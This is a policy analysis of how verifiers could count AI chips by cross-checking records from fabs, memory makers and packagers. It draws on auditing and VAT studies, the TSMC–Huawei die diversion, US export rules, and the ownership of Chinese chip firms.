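An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much false reporting depends on incentives. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year and measures their emissions. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

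The Gujarat High Court, which created the system, had included safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their license for inaccurate reports. These rules did little good. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors evidently did not take them all.

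Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit audits by private firms. They randomly selected half the plants in each region for a treatment that lasted two years and had four parts:

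- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

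Late in the second year, the agency made the same unannounced visits to a sample of the other plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' figures with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The treatment reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Pollution also fell at the treated plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at those with the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these plants cleaned up because the regulator, which reserves its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, would now receive reliable reports.

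Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the treated plants. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for a verifier who has to work with the existing companies, but it also means a memory maker that has been honest with one customer may not be honest with another.

Every treated plant received all four parts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues have some nonexperimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

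A memory maker reporting on its customer is much like the Gujarat auditors under the old rules, since the packager chose it and pays it. A verifier can choose who audits the memory maker's records, even though it can't assign memory makers to packagers at random. It could assign these auditors at random, pay them a flat fee from its own funds, and send a second team unannounced to repeat one audit in five. Repeat checks should also be more conclusive than in Gujarat, where a plant's emissions might really change between visits, because a record of last month's shipments shouldn't change.

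### Buyers and sellers who want different figures

Value-added tax (VAT) gives the two parties to a sale opposite interests in how they report it. A business charges the tax on its sales and deducts the tax it has paid on its purchases. If a mill sells $100 of cloth to a shirtmaker at a 20 percent tax rate, the mill can save $20 by leaving the sale out of its records, but the shirtmaker needs the sale on record to deduct $20. Hiding the sale from both sets of records gains the two companies nothing in total, so neither can afford to bribe the other to hide it.

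Pomeranz (2015) tested whether having both buyer and seller report a transaction protects the tax in Chile. According to Kleven and colleagues, randomized audit threats had much less effect on transactions reported by both sides. They take this as evidence that double reporting was already deterring evasion, leaving less for the threats to deter. Firms that were confident in their collusion might also have ignored the threats, but the way the tax is calculated gives firms little reason to collude.

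A memory sale has no such built-in conflict. The packager gains if the 400,000 stacks disappear from the records, and the memory maker loses nothing. Holding the last recorded holder responsible for missing parts would create a conflict, but only if the verifier knew how many stacks the memory maker had produced. Otherwise the memory maker could leave the same 400,000 out of its production record and avoid responsibility for them.

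VAT has a similar weak point at the end of the chain. A person who buys a shirt for private use can't deduct the tax and so has no reason to insist on a record of the sale. The secret user of diverted chips has even less reason to report receiving them.

A mismatch also only starts an investigation, and the company may respond by changing a different figure. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied this in Ecuador using a natural experiment, in which they compared groups created by events outside their control. Kleven and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, describe the finding as a limit on third-party information, which may achieve little when taxpayers can make offsetting changes to entries that are harder to check. For example, a firm that has to admit to higher sales can claim higher costs.

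The packager could do the same with scrap. If the verifier tells it about the surplus of dies and stacks in its suppliers' records, the packager could call the discrepancy an error, agree that it received all the parts, and claim that it spoiled enough of them for 50,000 packages during assembly. The records would then balance at a loss rate of 5 percent, even though the 50,000 packages would still be missing.

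To prevent this, the verifier should collect scrap figures before telling anyone that there is a gap. It should also require packagers to keep spoiled parts for inspection. The draft agreement counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and extending that rule to dies and stacks spoiled in packaging would create this requirement.

### When the government wants the false record

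In the Gujarat experiment and the tax studies, a public authority was trying to find out the truth, and it could fine people, pay them or withdraw their licenses. A chip verifier can't count on this, because when one state controls the whole supply chain, the authority with those powers may be the one hiding the chips.

A government can outbid any reward the verifier offers, but it usually wouldn't have to. If the verifier offered a memory maker $310 million, the government could confiscate the money and arrest the managers, and the managers would know this before deciding whether to accept. Threats also cost less than bribes, because the packager has to pay for silence each time, while a threat that everyone obeys costs almost nothing to maintain.

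Governments can also enforce a secret deal between companies. Companies that collude can't sue each other for breaking the agreement, which is one reason such agreements fail. Laffont and Martimort avoid this problem by assuming a third party who proposes the deal, tells each side what to report, and enforces the payments. They describe this third party as a stand-in for repeated dealings and say the assumption shows the most that colluders could achieve. A ministry could actually play this role. It could also order the fab and the memory maker to show each other their books, which would remove the mutual suspicion that helps the verifier.

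Copying the Gujarat reform could make matters worse if the government ran the central pool. When plants hire their own auditors, a government that wants false reports has to influence many separate audit firms, but if it assigns and pays all the auditors, it can select obedient ones. The verifier would therefore have to control the pool and recruit auditors whose careers and families are outside the government's reach.

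A government with something to hide still risks exposure when many employees know about it, because people quarrel, emigrate and make mistakes under any regime. But in the account by Kleven and colleagues, an employee exposes the scheme by showing the records to the government. When the government itself is behind the falsification, an employee needs a safe way to reach a foreign verifier, and protection that continues after they report.

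The concealing government would find it much harder to silence a memory maker in another country. It would have to bribe the company or threaten to stop buying from it, and the company could take the verifier's reward without fear of arrest at home, unless its own government was also involved.

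## How independent are the stages of the international chip supply chain?

Most large AI chips pass through companies in several countries, so a government that wanted false records at every stage would need help from abroad. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC fabricates the logic dies, mostly in Taiwan, and packages many of them. The memory comes from two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and an American one, Micron.

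### Fewer record keepers than stages

According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK hynix took 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent (rounded). A year earlier, SK hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15. No other supplier appears in the count. Logic and packaging are even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten say that TSMC's CoWoS packaging process has no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

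| Stage | Main companies | Links to other stages |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD and others | Customers of every stage below |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC | Also packages, and makes a part for SK hynix's newest memory |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Samsung also offers logic and packaging |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with outside firms such as ASE and Amkor | Outside firms package dies that others made |

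The fab and the packager in the running example would therefore often be the same company, in which case only the memory record could expose a diversion.

A single dishonest memory maker could make that record unreliable. Suppose the three companies supply the 8,000,000 stacks in the example in proportion to their revenue, which is only a rough guide because newer stacks cost more. SK hynix then supplies about 4 million, Samsung 2.6 million and Micron 1.4 million. To hide 400,000 stacks, SK hynix would have to leave out 10 percent of its output, Samsung 15 percent and Micron 28 percent. Anyone planning the diversion would presumably approach SK hynix first, because it would have to leave out the smallest share.

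TSMC and one memory maker could thus hide the 50,000 packages together. If each company has a 0.3 probability of refusing, the invented figure used earlier, a scheme that needs two companies has a 51 percent chance of exposure. If TSMC sent its dies to an outside packager, the scheme would need a third company, and the chance of exposure would rise to 66 percent. Outside packaging is growing. Amkor, an American company, broke ground on an expansion in Gwangju, South Korea, according to a November 2026 item on I-Connect007. Verifiers have some reason to welcome this growth, even though it means one more plant to visit.

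Chip designers deal with suppliers at every stage, which makes it harder to treat the stages as independent. Nvidia leads demand for HBM, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), and a designer of that size knows roughly how many dies it ordered, how much memory went into its chips and how many packages came back. This makes it the party best placed to detect theft by its suppliers. If someone at a packaging plant stole 50,000 packaged chips, Nvidia would probably notice before any inspector did. But the designer is also best placed to organize a scheme involving its suppliers. If Nvidia wanted to hide chips itself, it could ask each supplier separately to report 95 percent of what it supplied, and the suppliers would not need to talk to each other.

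A customer's leverage over a memory maker depends on the market, which currently favors sellers. In November 2026, an analyst at Counterpoint said that memory buyers were scrambling for supply and not haggling over price, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). According to the same article, the main new memory plants will not start production until 2028. A memory maker that can sell every stack to someone else has little reason to give in to a customer who threatens to leave or promises a larger order next year, but it will lose this protection when the shortage ends.

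### Base dies and Samsung

An HBM stack sits on a base die, which carries signals between the memory and the logic die. SK hynix used to make its own base dies, but in April 2024 it agreed to work with TSMC on those for HBM4, the newest generation, using TSMC's logic processes. Logic and memory had until then been separate businesses in separate countries, so the agreement seems to make the two stages less independent.

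It also creates a new record for checking a memory maker's own production figure. Each of these stacks needs one base die, so 8,000,000 stacks imply at least 8,000,000 base dies in TSMC's shipping records. If SK hynix understated its output and TSMC reported honestly, the surplus of base dies would reveal the understatement. The verifier had no comparable record before the agreement.

This drawback arises mainly when an outside firm does the packaging. A fab and a memory maker that sell to the same packager normally can't check each other's volumes, but a fab that supplies the memory's base dies can check the memory maker's. Where TSMC is also the packager, it receives the stacks and could check anyway. Years of joint engineering also give the two companies the kind of long relationship in which Tirole expected secret deals to last. On balance, the record of base dies supplied probably helps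 a verifier more than the fab's knowledge of memory volumes hurts, because the verifier can use that record to check the memory figure, on which everything else depends. Counterpoint expected visible HBM4 shipments only in the second half of 2026, so both effects are just beginning.

Samsung is a harder case because it can fabricate the logic die, make the HBM and join them in its own packaging plants, and it sells all of this as a single service. For a chip made that way, all three counts come from one company, and the chance of exposure in the simple model falls to 30 percent. Separate divisions keep the records, but they answer to the same chief executive. The verifier would have to use evidence from outside Samsung, such as the designer's purchase records, or ask for the working documents that many Samsung employees use.

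Few leading AI chips take this route today, since TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic. When TSMC makes and packages a chip with Samsung's memory, Samsung may be the best witness of the three memory makers, because it competes with TSMC for fabrication customers and would gain if TSMC lost its reputation. ITHome reports that Counterpoint's research director thinks Samsung could become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. A larger HBM share would help a verifier checking TSMC's output, and it would matter much more if Samsung also won the logic orders.

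### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

Between 2023 and 2024, a very large number of logic dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ended up with Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. The United States had barred Huawei from such chips since 2020, but the declared customer was Sophgo, which ordered the dies as its own product. TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026).

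In October 2024 TechInsights, an outside Canadian research firm that takes electronics apart to see who made the parts, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and identified the compute die as TSMC's. TSMC then informed the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, citing Reuters. Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

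The teardown showed where the die came from but not how many others there were. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that TSMC had made more than 2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Crypto News Navigator's *Huawei allegedly smuggled 2.9 million TSMC dies*, a secondhand account, attributes an estimate of about 2.9 million to an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The two figures could differ by as much as 900,000 dies. Huawei's later Ascend 910C uses two dies per processor, so that difference alone would amount to 450,000 processors, more than four times the top of the range Baker assumed for a serious violation.

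TSMC must have known almost exactly how many dies it made for Sophgo, because it invoiced for the wafers. Its records contained the quantity, the dates and the buyer's name, and nobody suggests that it falsified them. The missing step was comparing these records with those from later stages. Someone with access to TSMC's figures could have asked which packager received the dies and how many Sophgo products contained them. A couple of million dies with no matching product would have been difficult to explain.

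The memory makers might have supplied another clue. TechInsights took apart several samples of the 910C in 2025 and found TSMC dies alongside parts from Samsung and SK hynix, including an older type of HBM, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Three companies that Huawei did not own, and that the Chinese government could not simply command, therefore each had part of the evidence. Their independence did not help detect the diversion because no one was responsible for combining that evidence or had the right to see all of it.

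Sophgo might still have defeated the comparison by inventing a packager and a product, but it would have needed documents from more companies, any of which could have refused, and an inspector could have asked to see the finished goods. TSMC was not required to ask for the documents or the goods. It now faces a possible penalty of $1 billion, about twice the value of the wafers, and has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, according to the House Select Committee on China.

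### The foundry due diligence rule

The US government responded in January 2025 with a rule that makes fabs find out more about where their dies go. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, explains its reasoning in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A fab often can't tell how powerful a customer's chip will be, because contracts may forbid it to study the design file and the file can be hard to interpret. If another company does the packaging, the customer can have modest dies built into a product that exceeds the legal limit. The bureau therefore wanted to rely on facts that can be checked, such as the number of transistors in the finished package, which a fab can establish by talking to the packager.

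Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a fab or packager exporting a logic chip made with 16/14-nanometer or more advanced technology must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip that needs a license. The exporter can overcome the presumption if the US government has vetted the designer. Otherwise, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains, the exporter needs a statement about the chip's specifications from an approved packager, or from the fab itself if the fab does the packaging. The transistor limit is around 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year and on whether the package contains HBM.

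The first list of approved packagers had 24 names, including ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The bureau refused to consider companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. It said such companies risk "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to the fabs. This reasoning is very close to the definition of independence used here, and it covers who could compel a company as well as who owns it. TSMC seems to have gone further. CSIS cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders bound for packaging plants in China, even those of approved companies.

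The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. Because Sophgo is a Chinese designer, it could not have obtained approval and would have needed an approved packager to vouch for the finished product. This makes one stage check another, but the check is weaker for integrated companies. TSMC, Samsung and Intel may confirm the specifications of chips they package themselves, so the bureau must then rely on its own vetting and the threat of penalties.

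However, the system does not let the bureau reconcile quantities between stages, because the packager vouches for the kind of chip it is making but not the number. Fabs do report quantities to the bureau each quarter, with the designer and product name, but only for "authorized" designers, a provisional status for those in friendly countries that the government has not fully vetted. Fully approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are exempt, so the reports leave out most of the AI chips that a verifier would want to count. Memory makers have no part in the quarterly reports. To count chips across the stages, the bureau would have to drop the exemption and ask packagers and memory makers for quantities too. This would be a substantial demand, but it would use existing channels.

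The foundry rule's legal status has been uncertain for much of the time it has existed. Its worldwide license requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the same month that divided countries into tiers and limited chip sales to most of them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned that fabs might conclude that the foundry rule had lapsed too. He added that TSMC and the others were still following it, as far as the committee knew.

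On November 19, 2026, a new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. It kept the presumption about advanced chips but made it harder to overcome. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), statements from fabs and packagers are generally no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, in certain other countries under US controls, or in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. The US government must now have approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that restricted AI chips from any other designer need a license for every destination. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so details may still change.

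The change gives packagers' assurances less weight in the cases where the risk of diversion is highest. The bureau evidently prefers to choose the customers itself, which makes sense if it doubts that packagers can resist a determined customer. But the change also shrinks the main official experiment in using one stage to check another, and it is unclear whether the government can vet so many companies. In their analysis of the 2025 rules, the two CSIS authors, one of them a former TSMC lawyer, already doubted that the bureau had the capacity to enforce them.

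### Independent of whom?

The companies on the Bureau of Industry and Security's approved list are there because the U.S. government trusts them. The bureau says that Taiwan and the allied countries whose designers may qualify "share the U.S. government's interest in countering diversion," and that companies there are less likely to misstate what they make. A Chinese official could read this reasoning as an admission of bias.

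Under an agreement between the United States and China, each country would check the other's chips. TSMC and SK hynix could give a US verifier good evidence of how many chips China has bought abroad, because Beijing can't order them to lie. A Chinese verifier checking how many chips the United States has would need evidence from the same companies, but the US government has considerable power over them.

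The Chinese side can cite several recent events. Within days of the November 2026 regulation, TSMC paused several shipments to check whether they complied, including some for designers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, which cites Nikkei Asia. In 2025 the US government revoked the standing permission that let factories in China owned by Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC receive American equipment and materials, as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* describes. The possible $1 billion penalty would also be a US penalty on a Taiwanese company for dies made in Taiwan.

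None of these episodes involved a false record, though. Washington used its power to stop sales and obtain information, and the companies could comply openly. If it secretly asked a company to understate production to a treaty inspector, managers in Taiwan or South Korea would have to carry out the request among employees who owe the United States nothing, and the company would risk its reputation with every other customer and government. In return, Beijing could threaten the companies' factories in China. A company that both governments can hurt has strong reasons not to let either catch it lying, even if it is not neutral in the usual sense.

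So a Chinese verifier should give the records some weight, but less than an American verifier should. If TSMC and one memory maker would both have to cooperate, and they decide separately, the chance of exposure is 51 percent. If the Chinese verifier sees a 50 percent chance that Washington could force both to join and would never relent, the chance of exposure falls to about 26 percent. The verifier could improve on that by relying most on the companies furthest from American control. That means relying less on Micron, a US company, than on SK hynix and Samsung, which together have 83 percent of HBM revenue.

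South Korea's government has legal authority over the headquarters of companies that sell more than four-fifths of the world's HBM, and over Samsung's logic and packaging businesses. This concentration is a problem if South Korea is the country under inspection, or if a verifier suspects it of helping an ally. South Korea could already make AI chips entirely within its own jurisdiction, though probably not as many as TSMC can.

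### Moving the stages to the United States

The United States is trying to build the whole supply chain domestically, mainly to reduce its dependence on Taiwan. By May 2025, chip companies had announced over $540 billion of private investment in US production capacity, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments Section 232 Investigation* (2025). This total covers announced investments for every kind of chip and comes from an industry body arguing about trade policy.

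Logic chipmaking is furthest along. In March 2025, TSMC said it would raise its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, including two packaging plants. That October, TSMC and Nvidia presented the first wafer made there for Blackwell, Nvidia's line of AI chips. The Blackwell dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor broke ground on a packaging campus in Arizona the same month and planned to start production in early 2028.

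Memory is further behind. In 2024, SK hynix announced a plant in Indiana that is planned to start production in the second half of 2028, but it is meant to package HBM using memory dies from South Korea. In 2025, Micron planned to produce memory at its new Idaho fab in 2027 and to package HBM in the United States later. On those schedules, a US plant can make an advanced logic die in late 2026, but the HBM beside it still comes from Asia. For at least another year or two, and probably longer, almost every large AI chip will therefore have records made outside US jurisdiction.

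If the plans succeed, most of the owners will stay the same. TSMC would still run the Arizona fabs and SK hynix the Indiana plant, but the US government could issue orders to every plant directly. Foreign ownership would offer some protection, because head offices in Taiwan and South Korea also keep production and sales figures for their American plants. A Chinese verifier might reasonably ask the head offices for their copies.

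Elon Musk's proposed Terafab would combine logic, memory and packaging in one very large domestic plant. In January 2026 he said Tesla would have to build such a plant because he expected outside suppliers to fall short of its needs. It would put these stages under one owner in one jurisdiction, removing the independence between them. If it made chips for Musk's own companies, the customer would not be independent of the manufacturer either.

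## How far does one state control every stage in China?

China now has its own companies at every stage of AI chipmaking. The Chinese government can give orders to all of them, but it doesn't own them all. Some compete with one another, some depend on city governments with their own interests, and the larger ones publish accounts for investors.

### Who makes what

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) makes the logic dies. It is the only contract chipmaker in China with a 7-nanometer-class process, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). SMIC says little about AI processors. When co-chief executive Zhao Haijun explained its record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the AI-related products he named were power-control, specialty memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles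 as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026).

Most of the evidence that SMIC makes Huawei's logic chips comes from outside the company. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown traced Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor to SMIC's N+3 process. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* that Huawei's current AI processor, the Ascend 950PR, uses the same process.

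Other logic fabs are earlier in development, and most of what is known about them comes from unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that central and regional authorities have pushed Hua Hong, the second-largest contract chipmaker, toward advanced logic, with technical help from Huawei. Two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, are building pilot lines. Huawei itself is also reportedly adding two fabs, but it is unclear who owns them.

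Packaging has more companies and is better documented. SJ Semiconductor, which does advanced packaging, increased its revenue from 1.6 billion yuan in 2022 to 6.5 billion in 2025 and listed its shares in Shanghai in April 2026, according to udn's *陸封測四哥盛合晶微上市 飆漲2.8倍 市值衝上6,583億元 超車長電*. Li (2026) reports in *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* that the company has since begun building a 10 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for AI and data center chips. JCET, an older and larger packager, is also planning a $1.15 billion plant in Shanghai, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*. A third company, Tongfu, packages ordinary memory.

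Slow production makes it harder to compare these companies' records. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's chips take about eight months to go from the start of a wafer to a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. If output doubled every year, even accurate records would show enough wafers started each month to make 59 percent more chips than were finished that month. A verifier would have to compare each month's packaged chips with the wafers started eight months earlier.

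### Huawei's unnamed memory maker

HBM is the least settled stage. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, a November 2026 survey, reports that no Chinese company can yet make it in volume. Yet Huawei sells AI processors with HBM of its own design. Techzine's *Huawei challenges Nvidia with new AI chip technology* reports that Huawei announced two types in September 2025, HiBL 1.0 for the Ascend 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the later 950DT. In March 2026, Huawei launched a card with a 950PR and 112 gigabytes of HBM.

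Huawei has no memory fab and doesn't say who makes its HBM. It reportedly aimed to produce about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026. If it came near that target, either a Chinese plant makes far more HBM than anyone has reported, or Huawei has been using memory from abroad.

The best-documented candidate is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory that is stacked to make HBM. Tom's Hardware named CXMT as Huawei's partner in an earlier article but did not identify the maker in the November survey. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reports, citing two unnamed people, that CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. CXMT did not comment. Two designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head,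 are reportedly testing the memory, but neither they nor CXMT have publicly confirmed the trials, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*.

Another candidate is Fujian Jinhua, which makes an older type of memory and sells about 90 percent of it to Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei backs development of HBM memory in China*, the technology news site The Information reported in 2024 that Jinhua belonged to a Huawei-led, government-backed group that hoped to mass-produce an early form of HBM by 2026. The timing would fit Huawei's shipments, but nobody has shown that the group succeeded.

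| Stage | Company | Known to be in volume production | Sampled, planned or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | SMIC | 7-nanometer-class dies | Large expansion of advanced output |
| Logic | Hua Hong and fabs linked to Huawei | No advanced AI dies | Pilot lines and new fabs |
| HBM | CXMT | Ordinary DRAM only | HBM3 and HBM3E samples, HBM packaging plant due by the end of 2026 |
| HBM | Huawei (design only) | Ships in products, maker unnamed | New design due at a conference in February 2027 |
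| HBM | XMC | Other kinds of chip | HBM line under construction since 2024 |
| HBM | SwaySure | Nothing yet | DRAM line under construction, HBM doubtful |
| HBM | Fujian Jinhua | Older DRAM | HBM unproven |
| Packaging | SJ Semiconductor, JCET | Chip packaging | New plants in Shanghai |
| Packaging | Tongfu | DRAM and flash packaging, by its own filings | HBM2 samples, according to press reports |

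Low yields would also make a false HBM record easier to defend. Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK hynix. At a yield of 25 percent, a plant has to start 32,000,000 stacks to make 8,000,000 good ones. To hide 400,000 of the good stacks, it would only have to report a yield of 23.75 percent, which no outsider could call implausible. At a true yield of 70 percent, it would have to report 66.5 percent, a larger change in a better-understood process.

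The shortage may also make HBM easier to avoid. Tom's Hardware points out that chips for running AI models can use ordinary low-power memory, or DRAM bonded directly onto the processor. Chips for training large models still need HBM, so counting HBM would remain useful for those chips.

### Who owns the plants

CXMT has published the most detailed account of its owners. Its *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), an announcement to investors before trading began on July 27, lists the following shareholders with stakes of more than 5 percent.

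| Shareholder | Share before the listing | Board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Qinghui Jidian, an investment partnership | 21.67% | 1, chosen by its managing partner |
| Changxin Jicheng, an investment company of the city of Hefei | 11.71% | 1, through Qinghui Jidian |
| National chip fund, second phase | 8.73% | 2 |
| Hefei Jixin, the employee share plan | 8.37% | 1 |
| Anhui provincial investment company | 7.91% | 1 |

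An employee representative and four independent directors fill the other five seats. CXMT concludes that it has no controlling shareholder, because nobody owns more than half the shares or can choose more than half the board. That conclusion is reasonable by the usual standards of company law. But the national fund, the province and the city together hold 28 percent of the shares and four of the eleven seats. Under this test they count as three separate owners, even if they would act together on Beijing's orders.

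Local governments are even closer to the fabs. CXMT owns only about 31 percent of its subsidiary Changxin Xinqiao and 32 percent of its Beijing subsidiary. It controls both because other shareholders have agreed to vote with it, which gives it 73 percent of the votes at Xinqiao and 75 percent at the Beijing subsidiary. These shareholders include Hefei's industrial investment group at Xinqiao and investors from the Yizhuang development zone in Beijing. Two rival cities may therefore have some access to production figures, and anyone falsifying those figures would have to make the cities' copies match too.

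Two Alibaba companies held just under 5 percent of CXMT before the listing, and Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* lists Alibaba's cloud business among CXMT's main customers. If Alibaba wanted to hide chips, it would have some influence over the company whose memory record could expose it, but a stake that small wouldn't let it give CXMT orders.

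The state also owns shares in companies at the other stages. State-owned companies and the national chip fund have long been among SMIC's largest shareholders. China Resources, a conglomerate owned by the central government, took control of JCET in 2024. Tongfu's founder controls Tongfu, and the national fund holds a minority stake.

SMIC and JCET founded SJ Semiconductor, and the national fund and the American company Qualcomm later invested. According to udn, SMIC and JCET stopped being shareholders in 2021. But *SJ Semiconductor's STAR Market Listing*, an article by the company's Cayman Islands lawyers, Maples Group, calls SJ Semiconductor a joint venture subsidiary of SMIC. If that were still true, SMIC would have a stake in both the logic and packaging records. The udn account is probably right, because it dates the exit and reports a change of name in the same year.

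The national chip fund has invested in logic, memory and packaging, usually as a minority owner. It probably couldn't order a company to falsify a record through its votes alone, but directors it nominates could see what the company produces and tell the government whether the figures match.

Huawei's links between the stages may be stronger than the fund's. It buys SMIC's dies, reportedly helps Hua Hong, supports SwaySure and takes nearly all of Jinhua's output. Nvidia, by contrast, has to compete with other large customers for established manufacturers. If the reports are accurate, several of Huawei's suppliers could not be advanced chipmakers without its money, expertise or orders. They would find it hard to refuse Huawei a favor, even without government pressure.

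### What a company may tell an inspector

Chinese law would make it risky for a company to report a hidden diversion to a foreign verifier. The 2021 Data Security Law forbids organizations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate might not count as such a body, but few managers would want to test that in court.

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers economic development, science and technology as well as defense. Officials could therefore classify a chip plant's output, making it a crime for an employee to reveal the true figure. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret. Together, these laws would let the government demand that a company help falsify a record and punish anyone who spoke about it.

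Beijing could lift these restrictions in a treaty. In 2022, when Chinese companies faced removal from American stock exchanges, it made a similar concession and let US inspectors examine Chinese audit records in Hong Kong. A chip agreement could give memory makers and packagers standing permission to report. Without it, the government being inspected would approve each record before it left the country, and could change the figures.

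### Rivals, cities and false figures

Chinese chip designers have good reason to watch one another. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes a shortage of factory space more than of design skill. SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and raised its prices. Every wafer it makes for Huawei is unavailable to Cambricon and other rivals, so a rival would care if Huawei were receiving more than its declared share.

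However, a rival might not be able to tell, because it knows how many wafers it received but not how many Huawei received. It would also most likely complain to the Chinese government. That would help if Huawei were hiding chips from Beijing as well as from the verifier, since officials would want to find them, but not if Beijing had ordered the concealment.

The government may already decide who gets the wafers. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года* (2026), a Russian summary of Nikkei's reporting, says the state will probably divide advanced capacity among customers. This is weak evidence, and SMIC's Zhao says the company adjusts capacity to meet customers' demand. But if the summary is right, some ministry already has a list of how many wafers each designer receives, which is most of the information it would need to coordinate false records.

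Competition between local governments is another possible source of leaks. Hefei, Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Wuhan all host chip companies, and city officials want investment, jobs and credit for success, so they have more reason to exaggerate output than to hide it. They may resent an order to report less, but they would have little reason to tell a foreign government about it.

Beijing has received false or misleading information from its own chip industry. Hongxin Semiconductor, a Wuhan company founded in 2017, promised to invest about 128 billion yuan in advanced chipmaking, obtained money from a district government, and collapsed without selling a chip. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the head of the national chip fund and several people around him. If a government can be misled about whether a fab exists, it may also struggle to keep thousands of production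 records consistent.

Even so, Beijing wouldn't need to know the true figures to order every plant to report 95 percent of its output. The order goes wrong only if a plant has already been lying to Beijing and applies the percentage to its false figure. Suppose a memory maker has told officials that it produces 8,400,000 stacks when it produces 8,000,000. If it declares 95 percent of the inflated figure, it reports 7,980,000 stacks, enough for 997,500 chips. The packager reports 950,000 chips, so the verifier finds a gap of 47,500, close to the 50,000 that were hidden, but it couldn't count on such a lucky accident.

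### HBM missing from CXMT's prospectus

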